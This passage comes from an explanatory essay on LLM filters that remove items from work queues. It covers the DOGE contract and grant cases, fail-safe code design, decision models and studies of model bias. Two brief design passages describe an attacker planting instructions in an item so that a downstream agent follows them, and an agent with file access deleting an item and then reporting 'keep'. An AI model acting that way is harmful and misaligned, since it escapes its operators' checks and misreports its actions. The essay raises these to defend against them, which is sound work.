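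The script gave an older OpenAI model only the first 10,000 characters of each contract. Lavingia told ProPublica that he had to use a model the department was already paying for. In the first pass, the model extracted details such as the contract's number and total value. In the second, it decided whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one the department could cancel. The instructions told it to spare direct patient care, but did not specify what else a hospital needs to treat patients or which contracts the law requires.

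The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. In some cases the script had supplied an outdated version of the contract, and in others the model picked an unrelated number from the page. Public databases already held the correct values, so the script didn't need to ask a model for them. A filter that returned only "keep" or "remove" could not have passed on a false value. Lavingia said department staff later corrected these errors.

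The script marked more than 2,000 contracts as munchable, including several for internet service and one for a core part of the department's own purchasing system. It marked more than 500 on the grounds that the department's staff could do the work, although Lavingia said the department had a hiring freeze. Another contract covered the maintenance of ceiling lifts, which hospital staff use to move patients. The model put "not found" in every field for this contract, then classed it as munchable for lack of evidence that it involved essential medical care.

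The model treated missing information as a reason to cancel a contract. The cost rule implies the opposite, because a model with no information about a contract has no basis for being 99% sure that it is worthless. ProPublica also found that the prompt's only clarifications about past errors concerned contracts the script had failed to mark. Correcting only one kind of error pushes a filter towards the other, even if the other is more harmful.

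The script did not cancel anything itself. Lavingia gave department staff a list with the munchable contracts at the top, and he says no contract ended without human review. He also said, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says." Pete Kasperowicz, the department's press secretary, told ProPublica that career experts, contracting officials and senior leaders reviewed the decisions at several levels. He called the exercise a "commonsense precedent" and said the cancellations would free billions of dollars for veterans without harming their care.

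It is hard to tell how careful the review was. Staff told ProPublica they could not see who made the final decisions. Before Lavingia arrived, some employees had hours to defend a contract, and one email limited them to 255 characters. His list may have received more attention. The department said it had cancelled nearly 600 contracts in all, while Democrats on the Senate committee that oversees it counted 655. ProPublica matched at least two dozen cancelled contracts to the script's list, including one to maintain a gene sequencer used to develop cancer treatments.

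Two dozen out of 2,000 would suggest that staff rejected most of the script's suggestions. But the department had not given Congress a complete and accurate list of cancellations, so the true number could be much higher. Staff might also have cancelled some of the same contracts without the script.

#### Humanities grants

The evidence about the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency that funds scholarship, is better because grant holders sued and the court made the government hand over its files. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, Judge McMahon (2026) describes how DOGE used ChatGPT to help end grants.

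In early 2025 the agency's staff reviewed the grants it had awarded since January 2021 and rated how closely each one related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and other subjects that Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding. Two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, then took over. Fox ran ChatGPT on the grants that the staff had rated "not applicable". He entered each grant's short description from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to begin with yes or no and explain the answer in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither man read the grant applications.

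ChatGPT answered yes for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, because the project would celebrate the period's architecture and culture. It also answered yes for digitising old recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra. It answered yes for an edition of the surviving inscribed laws of ancient Rome because the edition would contribute to understanding Roman history and law.

McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred that DOGE wanted reasons to end grants, and supplied them. That is possible, but nobody seems to have tested it, and the wording of the question is a simpler explanation. Most humanities projects relate at least faintly to somebody's culture or identity, so asking whether a grant relates "at all" to DEI sets a very low threshold for removal.

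The agency's acting chair, Michael McDonald, did not know that ChatGPT had written the reasons. On 1 April 2025 he wrote to Fox that a grant should continue if the stated reason made clear that the grant had no DEI component, but that the decision was DOGE's. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice. McDonald later testified that some of the reasons made no sense.

DOGE ended more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million. McMahon found that 1,057 of them ended solely because DOGE had classed them as related to DEI. That number is not a count of ChatGPT's errors, because the final lists combined its answers with the staff's ratings, and some of the projects did concern subjects people commonly associate with DEI.

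DOGE might have ended most of the same grants without ChatGPT, in which case ChatGPT mainly supplied reasons for ending them. DOGE spared only about 40 of the grants awarded under President Biden, and McDonald testified that the aim was to start with a clean slate. Fox had also searched the grant descriptions for words such as "equality" and "tribal" before he used ChatGPT.

The government argued that the terminations lawfully carried out the president's orders and reduced spending, and that it need not subsidise all protected speech. It said McDonald had made the final decision. Fox described ChatGPT's answers as an "intermediary step", and the government suggested that ChatGPT, if anyone, had classified grants by viewpoint.

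McMahon rejected these arguments in May 2026. She ruled that DOGE had no legal authority to end the grants and had violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection. She called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument" and noted that neither Fox nor the government had identified any grant that Fox spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT. The government appealed in July, and the case was still open in late August, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

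A more accurate model would not have made the terminations lawful. McMahon held that the coherence of the classifications did not matter, because the government may not end grants over the views it thinks they express. The cost rule can't settle a dispute like this because it assumes that worthless items should be removed and that the person removing them has the right to do so.

Winning in court does not undo all the harm either. Katalin Balog, a philosopher at Rutgers University, had a 2025 fellowship that she says required her to take leave from teaching. DOGE cancelled the rest of her funding that April. Judge McMahon suspended the terminations that summer but did not order the agency to pay. Her final ruling came after the fellowship year had ended. It orders the government to withdraw the termination letters but does not require immediate payment, according to The Spokesman-Review's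 *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*.

#### Choosing a different queue

A designer can sometimes avoid this kind of harm by applying the same restriction to a different list. Suppose the staff at Veterans Affairs draw up a list of contracts to cancel, and the LLM may only take contracts off that list. If it wrongly removes one, the department keeps paying for something it doesn't need. If it wrongly leaves one on, the staff's decision stands. Either way, no patient loses a service because of the model.

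The drawback is that staff have to review the contracts themselves, so the model saves them little work. Lavingia said nobody could have reviewed them by hand in 30 days.

### Filters that block dangerous requests

For some filters, a wrong keep is worse than a wrong removal. For example, an AI company may screen the requests people send to its chatbot and block those that could help someone build a weapon. A wrong removal denies someone an answer to a harmless question, while a wrong keep could contribute to many deaths. If a wrong keep is 1,000 times as bad as a wrong removal, the threshold is 1/1,001, so the filter should block any request with more than about a 0.1% chance of being dangerous.

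Most of the requests such a filter blocks may be harmless. Suppose 100 out of a million requests are dangerous, and the filter blocks 95 of them along with 0.5% of the harmless ones. It then refuses about 5,000 harmless requests, or about 53 for each dangerous one it stops. The filter is still better than no filter if letting a dangerous request through does more than 53 times as much harm as refusing a harmless one.

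This calculation assumes that blocking a dangerous request prevents the harm. If half of the people the filter stops would find the same information elsewhere, it prevents only half as much harm, and the break-even ratio doubles to about 105. Harmless users may also be able to go elsewhere, which makes a refusal less harmful, but a nurse who urgently needs to know whether a dose is lethal may not have time to look.

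## Enforcing the restriction in software

A model may fail to follow a prompt that tells it only to remove items. A program can enforce the restriction by accepting only "remove" or "keep" for each item and ignoring everything else. This works even when the model has lost its instructions, as happened with OpenClaw.

The program limits the model only if the model has no other way to reach the queue. An agent that can run commands or write files could delete an item itself and then answer "keep". The designer should give the model the text of the items and no access to the system that stores them.

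### Constrained decoding

An LLM writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software around it picks one. Constrained decoding limits the choice to tokens that could still lead to an answer in the allowed format. It sets the probability of all the others to zero ("masks" them) and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.

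Suppose the only allowed answers are "remove" and "keep", each a single token. The model gives "probably" (the start of "probably-harmless") a probability of 50%, "keep" 30% and "remove" 20%. The software masks "probably" and rescales the other two to sum to 100%, so "keep" rises to 60% and "remove" to 40%.

For an allowed answer of *T* tokens, the same step happens *T* times:

probability with masking = *P* / (*Z*₁ × *Z*₂ × … × *Z*_T)

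Here *P* is the probability of the whole answer without masking, and each *Z* is the total probability of the permitted tokens at one step. No *Z* can exceed 1, so masking never makes an allowed answer less likely. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) uses this to prove that masking can't lower accuracy if the right answer is allowed and the prompt and any earlier reasoning stay the same.

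The proof counts an answer outside the format as wrong, but a remove-only filter can treat such an answer as "keep". Suppose the item in the example is a real bug and the software samples tokens according to their probabilities. Without masking, the filter removes the bug 20% of the time, because the answer "probably-harmless" leaves it in the queue. With masking, that rises to 40%. Masking can therefore make a filter more dangerous by turning a vague answer into a firm one. The designer can avoid this by rejecting answers outside the format instead of masking them, or reduce the risk by also allowing the answer "uncertain".

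### From answers to a shorter queue

A correctly formatted answer may still refer to the wrong item. If each item gets its own call, the code can reject any answer with a different number. In a batch, it can reject numbers that don't occur in the batch, but a model that writes 41 instead of 14 may still name another item. Random six-digit numbers make this much rarer, because an error in one digit will almost always produce a number that no item has. The model should also list the items to remove rather than those to keep, so that any item it leaves out stays.

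The code then builds the reader's queue from the stored originals, never from the model's copies. As a check, the kept and removed items should add up to the number of input items.

The software should keep an item unless the model returns a valid "remove", so that refusals, timeouts, and incomplete or missing answers all leave the item in place. When Demir (2026) tested ten models on 5,314 passages from American court opinions in *Commit or Abstain?*, the content filter of the company serving Claude Haiku 5.5 refused a passage from a criminal case. Demir could leave that passage out of the model's results, but a queue filter has to either keep or remove every item. Refusals may also be more common among the items that matter most, since a report of abuse is more likely to set off a content filter than a routine complaint.

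A programmer can easily get this backwards by writing code that keeps an item if the answer is "keep" and removes it otherwise. Both versions behave identically until something fails. If 2% of calls fail in the example queue of 1,000 items, the backwards version removes 20 items that the model never judged, including one real item on average. If the whole service goes down, the backwards version removes everything, while the correct version keeps the full queue.

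The code compares the number of proposed removals with the removal cap before carrying any out. If the number exceeds the cap, the code leaves the queue unchanged and alerts someone.

The model's written reasons go only into a log for people to read, not to any later program or model. Otherwise, an attacker could write an item that makes the model repeat an instruction in its reason, and an agent reading that reason might follow it. The action-selector pattern depends on the same separation, since the model passes on only a choice from a fixed list. The log should also state that a model wrote the reasons. The acting chair of the National Endowment for the Humanities weighed reasons for ending grants without knowing that they came from ChatGPT.

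In pseudocode, with one call per item:

```
filter(queue, cap):
    marked = empty set
    for each item in queue:
        answer = ask_model(item.number, item.text)  # empty if the call fails
        write_to_log(item.number, answer)           # for people only
        if answer has the right format
           and answer.number == item.number
           and answer.label == "remove":
            add item.number to marked

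    if size of marked > cap:
        alert_someone()
        return queue                                # every item stays

    move the marked originals to the removed pile
    return the other originals, unchanged
```

Only one path through this code leads to a removal. The table shows how the code handles five answers, three of them faulty, when the cap is 3.

| Item sent | Model's answer | Check | Result |
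|---:|---|---|---|
| 101 | 101, remove | Passes | Removed |
| 102 | 102, keep | Label is not "remove" | Stays |
| 103 | 103, probably-harmless | Label is not on the list | Stays |
| 104 | 140, remove | Number does not match | 104 and 140 both stay |
| 105 | "I can't help with this request." | No number or label | Stays |

If the code had trusted the number in the fourth answer, it would have removed item 140 because of a judgement about a different item. Keeping item 104 takes up at most a few minutes of the reader's time.

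The code can't verify that the first answer is right. If item 101 were the Android audio driver bug, an answer based on the invented lower limit of zero would pass every check.

### Typed decision models

A newer kind of model, the typed decision model, takes some text, a question and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option instead of a written answer. It can't return a label outside the list, and it writes no reasons that could reach a later step. According to *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026), the company TypeSafe released the first commercial one, Jev, on 15 September 2026. Demir reports that by October a community index listed more than 170 such models from many developers.

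*What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) describes the calculation as a single pass through the model that generates no text. TypeSafe has not published how Jev works, but many of the open versions use ordinary LLMs. The software labels the options A, B and so on, takes the probability the LLM gives each letter as its next token, and rescales these probabilities to add up to 1. This is the same arithmetic as one step of constrained decoding, except that the software reports all the probabilities instead of picking a token.

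Typed output itself does not seem to make the decisions more accurate. Tang and Zheng found no such advantage in their review of 28 early papers. In one experiment they describe, reading the option letters gave the same answer as letting the model write in every case where the written answer was valid. The only gain came from cases where the written answer was invalid.

However, a designer can compare the probability directly with the threshold from the cost rule. Jev reports probabilities in steps of 0.01, which is too coarse for thresholds much above 99%. If it rounds to the nearest step, a reported 1.00 could mean 99.5%, which is too low to justify a removal at a cost ratio of 1,000.

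The names of the options can also matter more than their definitions. Tang and Zheng describe a test in which researchers swapped the names "yes" and "no" while keeping the definitions the same. Jev's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, fell from 0.815 to 0.581, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Every answer was still a permitted option, so a format check would not have detected the problem. A designer who defines "yes" as "yes, this warning is worthless" should at least test the filter with the names swapped.

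### A test of eight decision models

In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested whether irrelevant details change the decisions of eight typed decision models and seven LLMs. They gave the models pairs of answers to the same question and asked which was better. One answer in each pair was better according to the datasets. They then changed one thing, such as the order of the answers, or added a false claim that 90% of people preferred the worse one.

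Each model received 13,251 altered prompts. It also received each of the 972 originals twice, which showed how often its verdict changed by chance. The researchers called a model biased in a test if the alteration clearly changed more than 5 verdicts in 100 beyond this chance rate. By this standard, each decision model was biased in three to eight of the twelve tests.

Emotional tone had the largest effect. Rewriting the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone cut a typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. The LLMs released in 2026 were about as susceptible. Some of this drop may reflect sound judgement, because both answers in each pair reached the correct result and the better one was only clearer and more coherent, which an emotional rewrite may spoil. In the paper's example of a frustrated tone, a comparison of two decimals "ruthlessly reveals the cruelty of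 reality". Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that only rewrites that preserve clarity could separate the effect of tone from the effect of lost clarity.

Swapping the order of the two answers changed 8 to 24 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, depending on the decision model, and at most 6 in 100 for the 2026 LLMs. This happened even though the prompt told every model to ignore the order. Code can cancel the effect of position by asking in both orders and averaging the two probabilities, but this doubles the number of model calls.

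A model is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence, and so on for other values. Good calibration did not protect the models from bias. Clef was the best calibrated model on the tone test's questions, with an average gap of only about 2 percentage points between its confidence and its accuracy, but a change of tone still reversed 29% of its verdicts. Calibration is an average over many items, so a filter can be well calibrated over a whole queue and still be badly wrong about the angry messages in it.

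Under most of the alterations (all except tone and invented citations on the better answer), only 3% of the verdicts given with more than 90% confidence changed, compared with 30% of those below 60%. But an emotional tone on the better answer reversed about half of even the most confident verdicts, so a high confidence threshold would not have prevented those errors.

A filter usually judges one item at a time, which Lukassen and colleagues did not test. It has no second answer to swap, but its options still have an order. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) reports that changing this order loses substantially more correct decisions than repeating the request does. In the pairwise test, three of the eight models always returned the first option when both had a probability of 50%. A filter that used one of these models, listed "remove" first and acted on the returned option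 would therefore remove every tied item. Comparing the probability with a threshold in code avoids this.

The result on tone could also apply to queues of human-written messages, such as complaints or benefit claims, where a filter might remove a real item because its author was upset. Tone matters less for code warnings, which an analyser generates from templates. A designer can test for this effect by rewriting some known real items in several tones and checking whether the filter still keeps them.

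Decision models' cost advantage will probably be smaller in a filter. At the median, a 2026 LLM cost 37 times as much as a decision model in the pairwise test and took six times as long, mostly because it had to explain its verdict. Demir asked LLMs for a single letter and used mainly inexpensive ones, some at discounted rates. The median LLM then cost 8 cents per 1,000 questions, about three times as much as the median decision model, which is so little that the reader's time matters far more than the model's.

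### Does a fixed format make the model less accurate?

A model that has to answer immediately with one word can't work through the problem first. In 2024 Tam and colleagues reported that models reasoned worse when they had to write in a structured data format such as JSON. The software company dottxt replied that the comparison was unfair. Masking was only one possible cause of the worse reasoning, because asking for JSON also changes the prompt.

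In 2025, Banerjee and colleagues proved that a model limited to a finite set of outputs, with no space for reasoning, can solve only a restricted class of problems. But Raspanti and colleagues found the same year that masking can improve the translation of sentences into logic, because it prevents malformed formulas.

Later work separates the effect of the prompt from that of the masking. *The Format Tax* (2026) attributes most of the loss to the request for a format, since masking made little difference when the prompt stayed the same. Nguyen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with eleven open models. In one of their tests, a model reasoned freely about how to join the last letters of several names, and then a second model extracted the answer, with or without masking. Masking the extraction step raised average accuracy by 3 to 6 percentage points for all six models compared.

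*The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns that for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, keeping to a format can use up a material part of the model's capability. The result may be a "wrong answer, valid schema", which a filter's code would accept.

A filter can follow the same two steps as the letter test. The model first reasons freely, then the code restricts only the final label and logs the reasoning. This takes more computation than asking for a label alone, but is worthwhile when the decision takes several steps, as with the negative count in the audio driver. Decision models skip the reasoning. Lukassen and colleagues cite a study in which Jev came within three points of GPT-6 when it could read the verdict directly from the text, but did worse on mathematics and code. Such a model is therefore a better candidate for deciding whether a search result is about the right disease than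 whether an array can overflow.

### When no label fits

Masking makes the model output an allowed label even when none is right. The simplest remedy is to tell the model that there may be no right answer. In *LLMs' Classification Performance is Overclaimed*, GPT-4 noticed that the right answer was missing in 41% of simple reading questions without such a hint and in 80% with one, given either as an extra option or in the instructions. The hint helped little with the bank customers' queries.

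Demir ran a similar test on current models. Each question included a passage that cites an earlier case, and the model had to choose which of five holdings (rulings on a point of law) the court cited it for. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, a similar holding from another case replaced the correct one. A sixth option was that none of the holdings applied. The table shows six of the ten models. The last column, calculated from Demir's figures, also includes wrong choices on questions that had a correct holding.

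| Model | Chose a holding when none was right | Chose "none" when one was right | Wrong holdings, all questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Jev (decision model) | 30% | 26% | 18% |
| d1-ultra (decision model) | 41% | 10% | 20% |
| pplx-decider (decision model) | 57% | 2% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (LLM) | 38% | 4% | 19% |
| GPT-6 Luna (LLM) | 67% | 3% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (LLM) | 81% | 3% | 42% |

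Jev was the best at noticing that the right holding was missing, but when the right one was there, it picked a wrong one more often than Gemini did. The two therefore ended up with about the same share of wrong holdings, and Jev answered "none" unnecessarily six times as often. In a filter, an unnecessary "uncertain" only adds reading time. That can be worth accepting when wrong removals do serious harm, but only if the filter also makes fewer of them, so the designer needs to measure both unnecessary "uncertain" answers and wrong removals.

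A decision model can be made more or less cautious. By default, pplx-decider recognised 43.5% of the questions without a right answer. Accepting "none" at a lower probability raised this to 57.7%, but also raised unnecessary "none" answers from 1.8% to 4.2%. Demir also tried accepting Gemini's answer only when pplx-decider agreed. This cut wrong holdings from 18.4% to 9.4% of questions and barely changed the share of correct answers, but it raised the share of questions sent to a person unnecessarily from 3.0% to 12.7%.

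In a remove-only filter, a separate "uncertain" label may prevent some wrong removals, even though it has the same effect on the queue as "keep". The designer could define "keep" to include all doubtful items, but a label's name may influence the model more than its definition, and "keep" sounds like a claim that the item is real. With only those two labels, the model may choose "remove" for an item it rates as probably but not certainly worthless. The designer can also send items labeled "uncertain" to a second check or to the most experienced reader.

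Models may use the label too rarely, as Codex did with the Android warnings, but there is some evidence that they use it on the right items. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) had Jev grade 25 dialogues on a criterion that human annotators could mark as not applicable. Jev abstained on all 7 dialogues that at least two annotators had marked this way, on 7 of the 8 that one had marked, and on 3 of the 10 that none had. It answered "No" on the remaining 8 and was wrong every time. Abstaining was therefore useful, but Jev should have done it more often.

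Adding an "uncertain" label changes the probabilities of the other labels. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) reports that every option added to a question shifted Jev's odds between the right label and its closest rival. Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each label avoids this but lowers accuracy by about nine percentage points. A designer should therefore add the "uncertain" label before choosing the removal threshold, and choose the threshold again whenever the list of labels changes.

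## Finding out which way the model errs

A model that can only answer "remove" or "keep" may still lean towards one of the two. On one set of 178 security alerts, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 had similar accuracy, at about 67% and 70%. But GPT-4o dismissed 6 of the 104 alerts about real attacks, while DeepSeek-R1 dismissed 46.

### Eight models with the same prompt

Rieger, Shah and colleagues (2026) report this test in *Possibilities and limitations of using large language models (LLMs) for alert classification*. They built a small network of virtual machines, attacked it with common break-in techniques and collected the alerts. To produce false alarms, they recorded the network's normal operation and did a few harmless things that look suspicious, such as entering the wrong administrator password several times. They gave eight LLMs the same short instruction to classify each alert as a true or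 false positive. The table treats each model as a filter that removes the alerts it classified as false.

| Model | Recall | False alarms kept | Gap (percentage points) | Workload saved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Olmo 3 | 96% | 91% | 6 | 6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95% | 73% | 22 | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 70% | 24 | 16% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 93% | 34% | 59 | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 92% | 54% | 38 | 24% |
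| GPT-4.1 mini | 83% | 55% | 27 | 29% |
| GPT-4.1 | 70% | 30% | 40 | 47% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 56% | 11% | 45 | 63% |

The gap is recall minus the share of false alarms kept, calculated before rounding. A filter that removed alerts at random would on average keep the same share of both kinds, so its gap would be about zero. The gap measures how well a model distinguishes real alerts from false ones, whether it tends to keep alerts or remove them. Olmo 3 had the highest recall, but only because it kept nearly everything. DeepSeek-R1 had the second-largest gap, yet it lost the most attacks because it called so many alerts false. GPT-4.1 did not favor either answer, since it got about 30% of each kind wrong.

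A designer can sometimes correct a model's tendency to err in one direction. For example, if a model that reports probabilities removes too many items, the designer can raise its removal threshold. This doesn't help much if the model can barely distinguish the items it should remove from those it should keep.

None of the eight would be a good filter for this queue. GPT-4.5 Preview, the best of them, removed 49 false alarms and 7 real alerts, so using it is better than keeping everything only if missing an attack is less than seven times as bad as reading a false alarm. The filter would do better in a queue with fewer real alerts. Rieger and colleagues mention a Microsoft dataset in which only 19% of the records are real, and at that base rate the break-even ratio would be about 42 rather than seven.

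These models are old (OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 Preview in July 2025), and newer ones may err differently. They also judged each alert without seeing the events around it, and names such as "soclab.internal" may have revealed that this was a test. The researchers also trained a much simpler classifier, a linear support vector machine, on labelled alerts from the same set. It kept 89% of the real alerts and 14% of the false ones. That gap is larger than any of the LLMs achieved, though it probably helped that the training and test alerts came from one lab.

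### Validators that approve almost everything

In another test, nearly all the models tended to err in the same direction. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had LLMs write comments to help high-school students fix 366 incorrect Python programs they had written. Human experts judged the comments from six of these LLMs and found about 7.5% invalid, because they gave wrong advice or referred to code that wasn't in the program. Fourteen LLMs then labelled each comment valid or invalid.

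Most of these validators recognised over 96% of the valid comments but less than 25% of the invalid ones. As filters, they would make few wrong removals but leave more than three quarters of the invalid comments in place. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of this weakness because 92.5% of the comments were valid. A validator with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would be right about 91% of the time, less often than one that approved every comment. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid comments, 53.5%, but recognised the fewest valid ones, 83.8%.

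Jain and colleagues call this tendency agreeableness bias. Their prompt may have added to it, because they attributed the comments to a teaching assistant and began the worked example with a comment judged valid. But they also warned the model that comments might be invalid.

Voting helped only a little, because the validators tended to miss the same comments. More than a quarter of the invalid comments got past all 14 validators, and a majority vote caught 19.2%. Jain and colleagues propose a *minority veto*, which marks a comment invalid if at least 4 of the 14 validators reject it. The veto caught 30.9% of the invalid comments and still recognised 95.5% of the valid ones.

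The veto would make a poor filter. Out of 1,000 comments, 75 of them invalid, it would remove about 23 invalid comments and 42 valid ones. Jain and colleagues designed it instead to estimate what share of an LLM's comments are valid, and for that purpose the errors partly cancel. The 42 wrong removals offset most of the 52 wrong keeps, so the veto would estimate 93.5% instead of the true 92.5%. Across the six LLMs, its estimate was off by at most 2.8 percentage points. If wrong removals are the more harmful error, a designer should require more votes for a removal.

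Their second proposal corrects the estimate with a regression, which takes the validators' error rates into account. Let *b* be the true share of valid comments, *r* the share of valid comments that a validator recognises, and *s* the share of invalid ones that it catches. Then

share approved = *b r* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *s*)

and therefore

*b* = (share approved − (1 − *s*)) / (*r* − (1 − *s*))

Suppose *r* is 0.96, *s* is 0.25 and the validator approves 93.9% of the comments. The true share of valid comments is then (0.939 − 0.75) / (0.96 − 0.75), or 90%. The denominator is the same gap as in the table of security alerts. A small gap magnifies errors, and here an error of one percentage point in the approval rate shifts the estimate by almost five points.

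Jain and colleagues fit the error rates of all 14 validators together, using the human labels to anchor the estimates. With labels for five of the LLMs, the estimate for the sixth was off by at most 1.2 percentage points on average. With no labels, the maximum error was 15.8 points.

A designer could use the formula to estimate how many real items a queue contains, but not to correct the filter's decisions, because it doesn't identify which items are real. The formula also relies on a model's error rates staying the same across sets of items, which Jain and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption.

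### Does the model accept whatever it is told?

Perhaps LLMs tend to agree with what they are told. In that case, the wording of the question would determine which way a filter errs. A model asked "Is this output valid?" would wrongly keep some items, while a model asked "Is this warning a false alarm?" would wrongly remove some.

The security alert results already cast doubt on the idea that models accept what they are told. An alert claims that something is wrong, so a model that accepts the claim should keep the alert. Olmo 3 nearly always kept the alerts, but DeepSeek-R1 usually removed them when given the same prompt.

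In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) test the explanation more directly by giving models false claims about code. They used 916 pairs of C and C++ functions, each with a vulnerable version and a repaired one. Eleven model configurations from four vendors carried out 16,572 audits, each ending in a verdict of "vulnerable" or "safe". In most audits, the model also saw notes from a static analyser. Liu and Gao had built the analyser themselves, so they could replace true notes with false ones.

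A *false assurance* was a false note that a vulnerable function contained the check it lacked. A *false alarm* was typically a false note that a repaired function still lacked the check added in the repair. Reading the function was enough to refute either kind. Liu and Gao compared the models' verdicts when given these notes with the same models' verdicts when given true notes about the same operations.

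False assurances reduced detection of vulnerable functions by 19 percentage points for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, and by 11 to 14 points for three other models. All five drops were statistically significant. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy on the repaired functions. For DeepSeek's Flash model they raised it, from 67% to 79% without reasoning and from 37% to 55% with reasoning. The alarm pointed the model to an operation, and the model then found the supposedly missing check.

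Accuracy is a poor measure of this effect, because a model that calls nearly every function vulnerable will detect most vulnerable ones whatever the notes say. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim:

asymmetry = increase in "safe" verdicts after false assurances − increase in "vulnerable" verdicts after false alarms

They developed this measure on four configurations, fixed the analysis, and then tested seven new models. On average, false assurances raised the share of "safe" verdicts by 11 percentage points, while false alarms lowered the share of "vulnerable" verdicts by 6. The asymmetry averaged 16 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10 to 24) and was positive for six of the seven models. The exception, Kimi K2.6, called 79% of the functions vulnerable even with true notes, and neither kind of false note changed its verdicts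 much.

These models tended to accept claims that the code was safe and to check claims that it wasn't. Flash without reasoning disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. Qwen-Plus, an older model, was an exception and disputed false assurances slightly more often than false alarms.

Flash could have caught many more of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it to check every claim in a separate call, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. But it also rejected 45% of the analyser's true statements that something was not guaranteed, compared with 2% of its true assurances. If a model behaves like this when it filters code warnings, both tendencies will make it more likely to remove warnings about real bugs.

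Liu and Gao suggest that claiming a check is missing prompts the model to look for it, while claiming it exists gives the model a reason to stop looking. They acknowledge that the study doesn't prove this. Establishing that a check is absent is also harder than finding one that is there, which may explain part of the difference.

Items in a queue often contain assurances, such as a code comment that the caller has already checked a length, or another tool's report that a path can never run. If an assurance is wrong, out of date, or written by an attacker, the filter may rely on it and remove a real bug.

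### Making the model check the evidence

Liu and Gao tried to fix this within the prompt, but their attempts did not work reliably. The most promising was to introduce each assurance with "to verify: the tool reports". On the first set of functions, this raised detection under false assurances from 64% to 82%. On functions they had held back, detection rose only from 38% to 45%, which could have been chance.

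The other prompt changes helped less. Asking the model to quote the relevant code before relying on a note produced a smaller gain that could have been chance. Printing the line of code that contradicted a false assurance made no difference. Deleting all assurances did not help against the false ones and lowered detection by 10 percentage points when the notes were true. In a pilot with 30 pairs, turning the notes into a checklist roughly halved the number of pairs the model judged correctly, because it called more functions safe after working through the list.

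Checking the notes in a separate call worked better. The first call compares each note with the code, and the second makes the decision after seeing which notes the code contradicts. On 300 new pairs, this raised detection when the notes gave false assurances from 54% to 66% for Flash without reasoning (*p* = 0.002), with no loss when the notes were true. Qwen-Plus's detection rose from 78% to 84% with false assurances and fell by 5 points with true notes, but both changes could have been chance. The method doubles the number of calls.

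The second call should include the contradicted notes, marked as contradicted. During development, this raised detection by 13 percentage points, compared with 6 when Liu and Gao left those notes out.

Reasoning doesn't consistently push a model's errors in one direction either. With no notes, Flash flagged 45% of the vulnerable functions without reasoning and 78% with it. The share of repaired functions it flagged also rose, from about 27% to 64%, so it was no better at telling the two apart. With the security alerts, by contrast, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was far more likely to dismiss an alert than DeepSeek-V3, which answered without reasoning. These were different models doing different tasks, so a designer can't assume that reasoning makes a filter more cautious.

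### Yes, no and the order of the options

People who answer surveys tend to agree with whatever statement they are given. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested five LLMs for the same tendency with nine sets of questions about legal texts. The neutral form of each question offered two options, such as "valid" or "void" for a contract clause. Other forms asked whether the clause was valid, or whether the model agreed or disagreed that it was.

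In English, the models leaned toward "no" instead. When Braun changed the neutral question to a yes/no question, negative answers became 31% to 203% more common, depending on the model. He found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

If a filter asks "Is this warning about a real bug?", a model that leans towards "no" would remove warnings about real bugs, while one that tends to agree would keep false warnings. In Braun's English tests, wrong negative answers rose by 12% to 330% when the yes/no form was used. Correct negative answers also rose for every model, so the change sometimes improved accuracy.

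Braun concludes that the models prefer the word "no" whatever it means, but his counts also fit other explanations. If a model is asked whether it disagrees that a clause is valid, "no" means that the clause is valid. Llama 3.1 8B chose the first option, such as "valid", 2,915 times in the neutral form, but gave the equivalent "no" only 1,390 times when asked if it disagreed. All five models chose the second option, such as "void", more often in every yes/no form than in the neutral one. They may have leaned towards negative judgements, or the neutral form may have favoured whichever option came first.

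Swapping the meanings of "yes" and "no" can separate these effects. *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on judging whether texts were positive or negative, with "yes" meaning positive in one version of the task and "no" meaning positive in another. The models leaned towards negative judgements and, separately, towards the word "no". *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes comparing yes/no and multiple-choice versions of the same question, because a preference for the word "no" should be stronger in the yes/no version.

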